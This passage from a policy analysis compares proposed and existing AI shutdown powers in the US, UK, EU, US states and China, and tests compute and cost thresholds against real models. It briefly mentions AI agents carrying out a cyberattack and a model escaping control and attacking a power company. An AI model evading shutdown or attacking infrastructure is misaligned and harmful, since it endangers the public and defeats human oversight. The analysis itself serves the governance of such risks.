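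A utility that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own server would not be a covered entity, and an order to the developer would not reach its copy. If two control rooms used the same model for the same job, only the one that relied on a hosted service would lose it.

California's legislature had already tried to deal with the infrastructure problem in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill also used a threshold of $100 million of computing, alongside a count of operations. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and any derivatives that the developer controlled. During a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Under the federal bill, that duty applies when the rules are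 written, months or years earlier. SB 1047 gave no official a power like the one in subsection (c), however, so the decision to shut down would have been the developer's own. Newsom objected partly that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The same objection applies to the federal bill, at least until a Secretary rewrites its definitions.

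### Would the American power work, and will it pass?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the bill would fail at its main purpose. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government very likely could not use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, because an order has to name a company and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended.

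Thierer also warns that companies would do only enough to meet the government's standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. This is more speculative, because he assumes that the market already rewards developers for being able to shut their models down. Lieu complains that no law requires companies to keep that ability. The bill would require developers to build and maintain a way to stop their models, which would have some value even if the Secretary never issued an order, since a developer could use it sooner than any official. Much of Thierer's case is against the government holding the switch, and leaves open whether companies should have one.

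The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu told Bloomberg Government earlier that month that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. Otherwise, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

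### Location and use in the British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and transport. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the bill through new clause 12 (NC12), set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to order data centres, or AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, to be shut down in an emergency.

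NC12 has no threshold for computing, cost or revenue. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that, in pursuit of some objective, infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence a physical or virtual environment. A frontier model meets this definition, as does a neural network that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand from yesterday's temperatures, and even a fitted regression might.

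The phrase "used or deployed" narrows the clause more. A data centre uses or deploys a system if the system is available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. The second condition has no minimum number of users, so the clause would cover a model that forecasts electricity demand, run by a vendor in a British data centre for a single electricity company, even though such a model has no bearing on concerns about superintelligence.

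The same forecaster on a server in the electricity company's own control room would normally fall outside the clause, because no data centre would be supplying it. It might be covered if the company's building counted as a data centre under the regulations. Automatic generation control would fall outside both because it runs locally and because it follows a formula that engineers wrote. The clause can therefore treat two copies of one small model differently depending on which building they run in, but it treats a frontier model and a small forecaster in the same data centre alike.

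A British shutdown order could also miss frontier models that run abroad. Foreign developers make the leading models and can serve British customers from data centres in other countries. NC12 would place its duties on data centre operators, who would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure line to the minister and rehearse shutdowns. An order to a data centre in Britain would not stop a model that serves British users from Virginia. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, makes a related point in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He welcomes emergency powers but argues that Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies already gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo sells a domestic alternative, but Britain does depend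 on foreign providers.

### What the British emergency test narrows

The minister could use these powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Having reasonable grounds is easier than determining that an incident has occurred, as the American proposal requires, but the danger has to be much greater than that posed by an assistant ignoring an instruction.

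This test restricts when the minister can act far more than what the minister can stop. Under the American bill, an order goes to the company whose technology was involved, but NC12 doesn't require any such involvement. Once an emergency existed, regulations could let the minister shut down any data centre, or any AI system that met the definition, even if it had played no part. A forecasting system with no role in the attack could lawfully be shut down, unless the regulations added a limit that the clause leaves out.

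A narrow model could even cause the emergency. The bill's concept of a compromise, as restated in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), includes anything that damages a system's reliability, so the cause need not be an attack. If a cloud-based forecaster went badly wrong and helped cause a widespread blackout, the minister might have grounds to stop it. That would be a sensible use of the power, but an operator would almost certainly have stopped trusting the forecaster by then.

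Ordering a data centre to close would be blunter, since it would stop everything in the building, AI or not. If an operator failed to meet its duties, or seemed about to, officials could also get power to step in and close the premises or turn off the systems. The clause does not require anyone to weigh the disruption a shutdown would cause, and it does not mention backups. It does have protections that the American bill lacks. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If officials had stepped in, the High Court could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

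Under the British clause, officials who closed a data centre would have to give written notice to the operator or provider. Neither the officials nor the data centre would have to warn customers, such as an electricity company whose weather feed was about to stop. The American bill is better on this point because it would require developers to notify their users where practicable.

ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, backed the amendment. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that the power would help if attackers were using British data centres for cyberattacks, or if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The first example fits the text, provided the public or essential services could use the AI involved. The second fits poorly, because a model still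 in training is not available to the public or to essential services, and building it does not compromise anybody's network. NC12 would therefore give the minister no clear power to stop the project its supporters fear most, though it would cover a small forecasting model. The provision closest to Miotti's concern is a duty to publish reports every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

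### The government's alternatives to a kill switch

Eleven MPs from several parties signed Sobel's clause, but the government did not endorse it, Computer Weekly reports. The Commons debated it on 16 June 2026 in a group with more than a dozen other new clauses. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that several speakers in the debate treated kill switches as a threat. One MP recalled how Norway and Denmark had discovered them in hundreds of buses imported from China, which meant that somebody abroad could have disabled whole public transport networks. He was not discussing NC12, but his example is relevant because an attacker would also value control of a mechanism that lets a minister close a data centre quickly. That risk is one reason the clause's requirement for secure communication matters.

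Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords with an amendment that would have allowed the government to shut down AI systems and data centres, according to ITPro. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he stressed that the power should be used only as a last resort, to halt "a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". To act before a compromise, the government would need an earlier trigger than the one in NC12, which requires a network to be in trouble already. Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill that would effectively halt the development of superintelligence, which matches ControlAI's main worry much better than a clause in a cybersecurity bill does.

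The government's own amendments, in the House of Lords list of 4 September, would let a minister direct an organisation that carries on an essential activity to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove, disable or modify them. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary because of a risk to national security, and proportionate to its purpose. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* quotes Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, describing this as a parallel regime for high-risk vendors. The amendments do not mention AI, but they could cover a hosted model, since it is a service, wherever its supplier is based.

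Such a direction could be more precise than either kill switch. The minister could tell a grid operator to disconnect an assistant built on a suspect frontier model but leave the operator's forecasting system running. The direction would have to name the supplier and the product, and allow a reasonable time to comply. The operator could use that time to switch to its fallback, but it also makes the power slow for an emergency. The direction would protect the grid from a rogue model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

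The table shows how much the powers differ when applied to the four systems from the control room. The first column assumes that the control room and the vendors' computers are in the United States, and the other columns assume that they are in Britain.

| System | American emergency order | NC12 order against AI systems | NC12 order closing a data centre | British supplier direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
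| Demand forecaster, built in-house on a local server | Runs | Runs | Runs, perhaps without fresh weather | Out of reach, as there is no supplier |
| Weather model in a vendor's cloud | Runs | Could stop if learned | Stops if hosted there, learned or not | Operator could have to stop using it |
| Controller without machine learning | Runs | Runs | Runs | Operator could have to disable it if a supplier provided it |
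| Hosted assistant built on a frontier model | Stops if the order covers that model | Could stop | Stops if hosted there | Operator could have to stop using it |

Only the supplier direction could reach the controller, because the other powers depend on a definition of AI or on what happens in a data centre. That makes the direction suitable for cases of tampering, which can affect conventional software too.

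On 19 October the government went further and tabled an amendment about AI itself. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. Neither account mentions a power to shut a model down.

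On Smith's reading, a model falls within the government's clause because of its place in infrastructure. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, both the model and its developer could come into scope as a critical supplier. The clause might therefore exclude a frontier model that no essential service uses but cover a much smaller one in a control room. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and she fears that more regulation would add to the delays. She also objected that peers and MPs would have little time to examine the clause, since the government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, with a debate expected on 26 October. Telecompaper reports that ministers planned to consult industry and make secondary legislation,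 and those regulations could do as much as the clause itself to determine which models it covers.

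## How does existing law separate general-purpose models from AI in infrastructure?

By late November 2026 neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 had become law, but legislators elsewhere had already distinguished general models from AI in infrastructure for other reasons. The European Union's AI Act is the most useful case because it regulates both. It classifies models by how general and capable they are and finished systems by what they are used for, and different officials can stop each kind.

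### What counts as AI in Europe

The Act defines an AI system much as NC12 does, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers its outputs from its inputs (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, including the 2026 amendments). New England's demand forecaster would seem to qualify if it ran in Europe, but automatic generation control would not, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote.

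The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025. They are not legally binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out. The guidelines exclude four kinds of software: tools that speed up mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (such as the rules of thumb in an old chess program) and simple predictions, such as estimating a shop's sales from its past average. They also exclude established methods such as linear regression, so the regressions that New York's grid operator uses would probably not count as AI in Europe, though they would under the Texas operator's terms. A physics-based weather model that uses machine learning only to speed up its calculations also falls outside the definition.

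A neural demand forecaster is harder to classify. The guidelines treat long and settled use as one sign that software does only basic data processing, and New England's neural networks have been in use for decades. But they do much more than calculate averages of past figures, so the forecaster is probably still an AI system. If an emergency order used this definition, the operator's lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

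### General-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

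The second half of that test excludes large specialised models. The Commission's examples of large models that do not qualify include one that only models weather or other physical systems. A weather foundation model would therefore not count as general-purpose under the European test, however much its training cost, but the American bill could cover it once the computing cost passed $100 million.

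The Act has a higher tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, between the two European thresholds.

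The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Read literally, that would exclude an unreleased model like the one involved in July's attack on Hugging Face. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the preamble lifts the duties for a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could therefore contest the Commission's authority over an unreleased model, and that dispute would be hard to resolve during an emergency.

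### AI in critical infrastructure

The Act's main rules for infrastructure apply to "high-risk" systems. One category covers AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The amount of computing does not affect this classification, so a tiny model that monitors water pressure and warns of a burst main could be high-risk even though a frontier model that drafts the water company's letters would not be.

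In July 2026 the EU narrowed its definition of "safety component". A component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property, or if it fulfils a safety function, but the second route now covers only components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function.

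A demand forecaster whose purpose is to schedule power plants at low cost would fail the first test. It might still pass the second, since a badly wrong forecast in a heatwave could contribute to a blackout. The operator would reply that reserve plants and human staff stand between a bad forecast and a blackout, so the forecaster's failure alone does not endanger anyone. The Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and they may settle such cases. An outage assistant that only advises engineers would probably not be classified as high-risk, because its purpose is to assist users.

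A system on the high-risk list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, assesses this itself. It must write the assessment down before the system goes on sale, and authorities can ask to see it.

### Who can stop each kind, and from when

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as the last of three escalating powers. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and then request measures. A provider that refuses risks a fine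 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, but does not have to. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This process suits a dispute over safety testing much better than a model that is attacking other computers. The article sets no deadline for compliance. Christoph also warns that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and he cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

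The Act also defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, not for models. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, only a recall would amount to a shutdown. A company that hosts its own model could comply with a recall by switching the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model could do little more than take down the download page.

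National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules in each member state, handle most AI systems. When a system presents a risk, the authority evaluates it and, if it finds a breach of the Act, tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act in time, the authority must itself take provisional measures to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system (Article 79, ai-act-law.eu). A separate article covers high-risk systems that comply with the law but are still dangerous.

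A European authority would have trouble recalling software that a grid operator wrote for itself, though it could still demand corrective action. The definition of recall covers a system "made available to deployers", and an operator that builds a forecaster like New England's for its own use has not made it available to anyone.

The EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems, such as the pressure monitor at a waterworks, to let the person overseeing the system halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, including frontier models that thousands of companies depend on.

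The stop-button rule is not yet in effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law, which delayed the main high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
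| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

For sixteen months, the Commission can act against a general-purpose model while the main duties on infrastructure systems are not yet in force. The national authorities' procedure is not delayed, but those authorities will have few duties to enforce against a grid operator's AI until December 2027.

Many existing systems will remain exempt from the duties after the deadline. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system into service before then, further units of the same type and model need no extra certification as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change ends this grace period. Utilities replace control equipment slowly, so Europe may have old and new systems doing the same job under different rules for years.

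### When the model beneath a product disappears

Suppose a vendor sells European grid operators a tool that detects dangerous overloads and disconnects lines to protect equipment. The tool runs on a frontier model that another company developed and hosts. The tool is a high-risk system because it is a safety component, and the vendor has tested and documented it properly. The Commission then has the developer withdraw the frontier model for reasons unrelated to electricity.

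The Act has no provision for what happens to the tool. If "withdrawal" only prevents new supply, existing customers might keep their access, and the tool would then work as before. If the developer recalls the model and switches it off, the tool stops, even though no authority has found anything wrong with the tool itself. The Commission's request goes to the model's developer and does not require the consent of the vendor or the grid operators, although neither has done anything wrong.

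The vendor could move the tool to another model. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the original safety assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Replacing the model that decides when to disconnect a line would very likely qualify, and the vendor would have to assess the tool again. Vendors of AI for critical infrastructure carry out this assessment themselves, so a well-prepared one might finish quickly. But it would be testing a safety system in a hurry, and its customers would have to operate without that system until the assessment was done.

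Because the rule depends on what the original assessment foresaw, a vendor that had tested a second model and planned for the switch in that assessment could probably change models without repeating the assessment. For older products, replacing the model could count as a significant design change and end the grace period. A government's decision to withdraw one company's model could therefore bring another company's product under the full high-risk duties for the first time.

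National authorities may get no warning either. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and require it to notify the national authority before it restricts or withdraws such a system. But systems in critical infrastructure are exempt from the AI Office's sole charge, so the duty to notify does not clearly cover them, and Article 93 has no notice rule of its own. The exemption is sensible because national authorities know their own grids and waterworks better than the AI Office does. But it leaves the power to stop a model with a different authority from the one that understands what would happen if an infrastructure system running on that model stopped.

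The powers are more precise in the opposite case, where the tool itself was at fault, because a national authority could recall it while the frontier model stayed available to everyone else.

### American states begin with the developer or the facility

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models and the companies that develop them. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure for systemic risk. The most extensive duties apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares several countries' rules. These developers have 24 hours to report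 an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 targets frontier developers too.

These laws do not cover a utility's forecasting models, and an order against frontier models should not cover them either. But the exclusion does not depend on how a model is used, so a frontier model that only writes advertisements has the same status as one that helps run a power station. California and New York also give officials no emergency power to switch a model off. Incident reports would still help officials trace an attack like July's, but only after the developer has recognised the incident.

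The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced that January, would have required operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to be able to disable that control and return to human operation within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause and annually test a plan for running the facility without AI.

Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill in April. The final text, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the operator have a reasonable risk management policy that takes a recognised standard into account. The operator writes this policy after putting the system to work. The operator need not keep a backup or be able to switch the AI off.

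Even that duty applies to few systems. The Act covers only "critical" AI, meaning systems designed to make, or be a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which it never defines. In other states' consumer-protection laws, notably Colorado's, the phrase refers to decisions about jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, it would find that software controlling a substation makes no consequential decisions. The Act also excludes narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, and tools that answer questions in ordinary language under a policy against unlawful content. A demand forecaster could plausibly be excluded as preparatory, and a chatbot built on a frontier model would be excluded as a question-answering tool.

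Another part of the Montana law may have more effect on a shutdown. If a state or local government restricts the private use of computing for lawful purposes in a way that infringes rights to property and free expression, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The introduced bill listed returning AI-controlled infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final text mentions only having a risk management policy. A Montana official who ordered every AI system in the state to stop would face a strong legal challenge from the owner of a harmless forecasting system. However, the law does not limit the federal government, and a court might not treat a single emergency order as one of the "government actions" it restricts, since the definition lists laws, rules, permits and similar measures. The law is still unusual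 among those discussed here because it requires restrictions to be narrow.

### China's public services and emergency plans

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public. Zhang and colleagues explain that a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment includes checks on discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if a breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

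The Interim Measures do not apply to an organisation that uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would not cover a language model that a Chinese grid company installed for its own engineers, even if the public used the same model through an app. Regulators could suspend the app and leave the company's copy running. That would avoid disrupting the grid if the problem were in the app, but it would not help if the problem were in the model itself. The Measures also do not cover software that forecasts electricity demand, because it generates no text, images or other content for the public.

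Chinese authorities have gone further in planning for AI emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out steps for preparing, monitoring, responding and recovering. They cover generative services and their providers, so a faulty neural network in a waterworks would have to fall under another plan.

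Zhang and colleagues propose that China require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures if a model crosses set capability thresholds. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An emergency shutdown is much closer to a fire escape, so the proposal offers limited guidance on one. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, comes closer to a shutdown. It sets "red lines" for capabilities such as helping people to acquire biological weapons, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on a model's further development or release.

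### Putting these definitions into an emergency order

A government that has to act quickly might copy one of these definitions into its shutdown order. The table applies each definition to three of the control-room systems, assuming that the grid operator built the forecaster, bought the weather forecasts and gave the assistant only to its own staff.

| Definition copied | Neural demand forecaster | Large learned weather model | Assistant built on a frontier model |
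|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI system | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU: high-risk system in infrastructure | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if it has a safety role |
| EU: general-purpose model | Not covered | Not covered | Its model is covered |
| California: frontier model | Not covered | Not covered | Its model is covered if above 10²⁶ operations |
| Montana: critical AI | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered if it only answers questions |
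| China: public generative service | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model comes closest to what an order against frontier models needs. But it would also cover hundreds of models far below the frontier, and it might exclude a frontier model that hasn't been released.

These definitions fail for an emergency shutdown because legislators wrote them for other purposes. The EU could define an AI system broadly because most systems that meet the definition face few duties or none, and a company wrongly labelled high-risk has to produce documents and run tests. In an emergency order, the same mistake could turn off a working safety system within hours. California's revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of its fullest disclosure duties, but a small company's model can also escape human control. A company below the threshold might also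 be running a stolen copy of a model from a company above it.

A deeper problem with the high-risk category is that it relies on the provider's intended purpose. This works for a lift or a pressure monitor, which will keep doing roughly what it was designed to do. A model that has escaped control will not keep to its intended purpose, so one sold for customer service could be breaking into a power company while still documented as a customer service tool.

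The records these laws create could be more useful to officials than their definitions. Developers must notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives it a list of the largest models and whom to call about them. Providers will also have to register high-risk systems, and each country will hold the entries for critical infrastructure. If the register records the underlying model and somebody keeps it up to date, officials could use it to check which safety systems depend on a model before they order its developer to switch it off.

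## Can a technical test tell the two kinds apart?

Training a frontier model takes almost fourteen orders of magnitude more computing than training New England's demand forecaster, so nearly any test would separate the two. The hard cases are large specialised models and small general ones. In an emergency, unlike in ordinary regulation, somebody also has to apply the test within hours. The four available tests are training compute, training cost, measured capability and breadth of tasks.

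### Measuring training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60%. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The other method starts from the model:

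compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training examples

For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A simple estimate from those two numbers puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Meta's 16,384 H100s would take 67 days to perform at 40% utilisation. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when thresholds are ten times apart.

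Deciding which computation to count can matter far more. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. Leaving out the search would shrink its total more than 500-fold. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the moves were useful mainly for training that one program. At that rate, training on two billion moves would take more than 10²³ FLOP and produce a system that can only play Go.

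A developer with good records could produce these figures in minutes, but officials would have to take its word for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on self-reported company figures, with no independent technical check. A cloud provider could roughly confirm the chip-hours if the law let it share them.

Seizing a copy of an unknown model would not settle the question either, because officials could count its weights but not the tokens it had learned from. Training a model with 70 billion weights would take 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP on one trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10²⁴ on 15 trillion, so a model of that size could fall below or above a 10²⁴ threshold.

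### Where real models fall

If each of the New England forecaster's 25 networks has 10,000 weights and goes over ten years of daily records 1,000 times, training them all takes about 5 × 10¹² FLOP. An H100 could do that in roughly a hundredth of a second. Even if this estimate were a million times too low, the total would still be far below 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

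Weather models come much closer to the draft treaty's lowest threshold. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which predicts global weather ten days ahead, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Training would have used 2.1 × 10²² FLOP at the chips' peak speed, or about 9 × 10²¹ at 40% utilisation. GraphCast could therefore be just above or below the threshold, depending on the actual utilisation, which only its developer knows.

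ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion weights and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the company. That is 7% above the level at which the draft treaty would ban new training, but the two methods usually disagree by much more than that.

| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England's forecaster | Predicts electricity demand | About 5 × 10¹² (illustrative) | None |
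| GraphCast | Predicts weather | 0.9–2.1 × 10²² | 10²² or none |
| ESM3 | Generates and analyses proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General language model | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | General language model | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General language model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Three-month run on 100,000 H100s | Frontier scale | About 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

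The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, who describe both as near the frontier in 2025. The leading American developers do not publish how much computation their models used, so the last row is a calculation for a cluster the size of the one Elon Musk's company xAI was running in July 2024. A frontier model from late 2026 may well have used more.

The training compute of ESM3 and DeepSeek-R1 differs by only a factor of four. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would separate them, but a slightly larger protein model would exceed it and be misclassified as general. Raising the threshold to 10²⁵ would spare every specialised model in the table, but also two general models that can write software.

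Advocates of international limits on AI also disagree about where to set a compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a specific limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two, including Aguirre's, set it at 10²⁷. The lowest limit would prohibit a repeat of ESM3's training unless it were exempted. The 10²⁷ limits would allow every run in the table, but both proposals also restrict the speed of computing, which could rule out the largest runs.

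### What $100 million buys

The American bill sets its threshold in dollars, which can be converted into FLOP. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ seconds. At 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that comes to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation of 20% would halve the total, and 60% would raise it to about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Eight-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use, would roughly double both the chip's speed and the total.

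The hourly price makes at least as much difference. The last column below shows what Llama 3.1 405B's final training run (about 26 million hours at 40% utilisation) would cost at each price.

| Price per H100-hour | Hours for $100 million | FLOP for $100 million | Cost of Llama 3.1 405B's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $106 million |
| $3 | 33 million | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | $79 million |
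| $2 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | $53 million |
| $1 | 100 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | $26 million |
| $0.50 | 200 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | $13 million |

The bill would cover Llama 3.1 405B at $4 an hour but not at $3. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same $100 million would buy about twice as much computing every two years. Better algorithms would also let developers train more capable models with less computing, so the bill would miss increasingly capable models unless the Secretary lowered the dollar figure.

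The U.S. House bill has the Secretary determine "the prevailing market price of cloud computing" but does not say which chip to price. Newer chips cost more per hour and do more in each hour, so pricing old hours at a new chip's rate would exaggerate the cost. The bill also does not say whether to count experiments and abandoned runs, and counting them could push a model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude them when measuring compute, arguing that they advance the field in general.

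A developer's finance department could add up its chip-hours within a few hours. Outsiders could at least rule some models out, because a company with 10,000 H100s and 90 days can't use more than 21.6 million chip-hours, worth $43 million at $2 each. A utility running eight H100s all year would use about $140,000 worth, so an official could confirm by phone that the models it trains itself are well below the American threshold.

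The same utility could more easily cross a threshold of 10²² FLOP. Its eight chips could reach it in 36 days, at a cost of about $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. (Scher and colleagues' estimate of about a week for 16 chips implies faster, lower-precision arithmetic.) On the same assumptions, ESM3's training would cost about $1.5 million and DeepSeek-R1's about $5.6 million, both far below the American threshold. The cost test excludes most narrow models, but it also excludes general models that cost a twentieth as much as the threshold.

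### General ability below the threshold

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can produce a capable model with less compute. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored 15 language models by the difficulty level at which each gets half the questions right. A model with 14 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 4.13. Llama 3.1 405B, with almost thirty times as many weights, averaged 3.73. Using 10²⁵ FLOP to train the small model would have taken about 119 trillion tokens, several times what leading developers are known to have used, so its training compute was almost certainly below that threshold.

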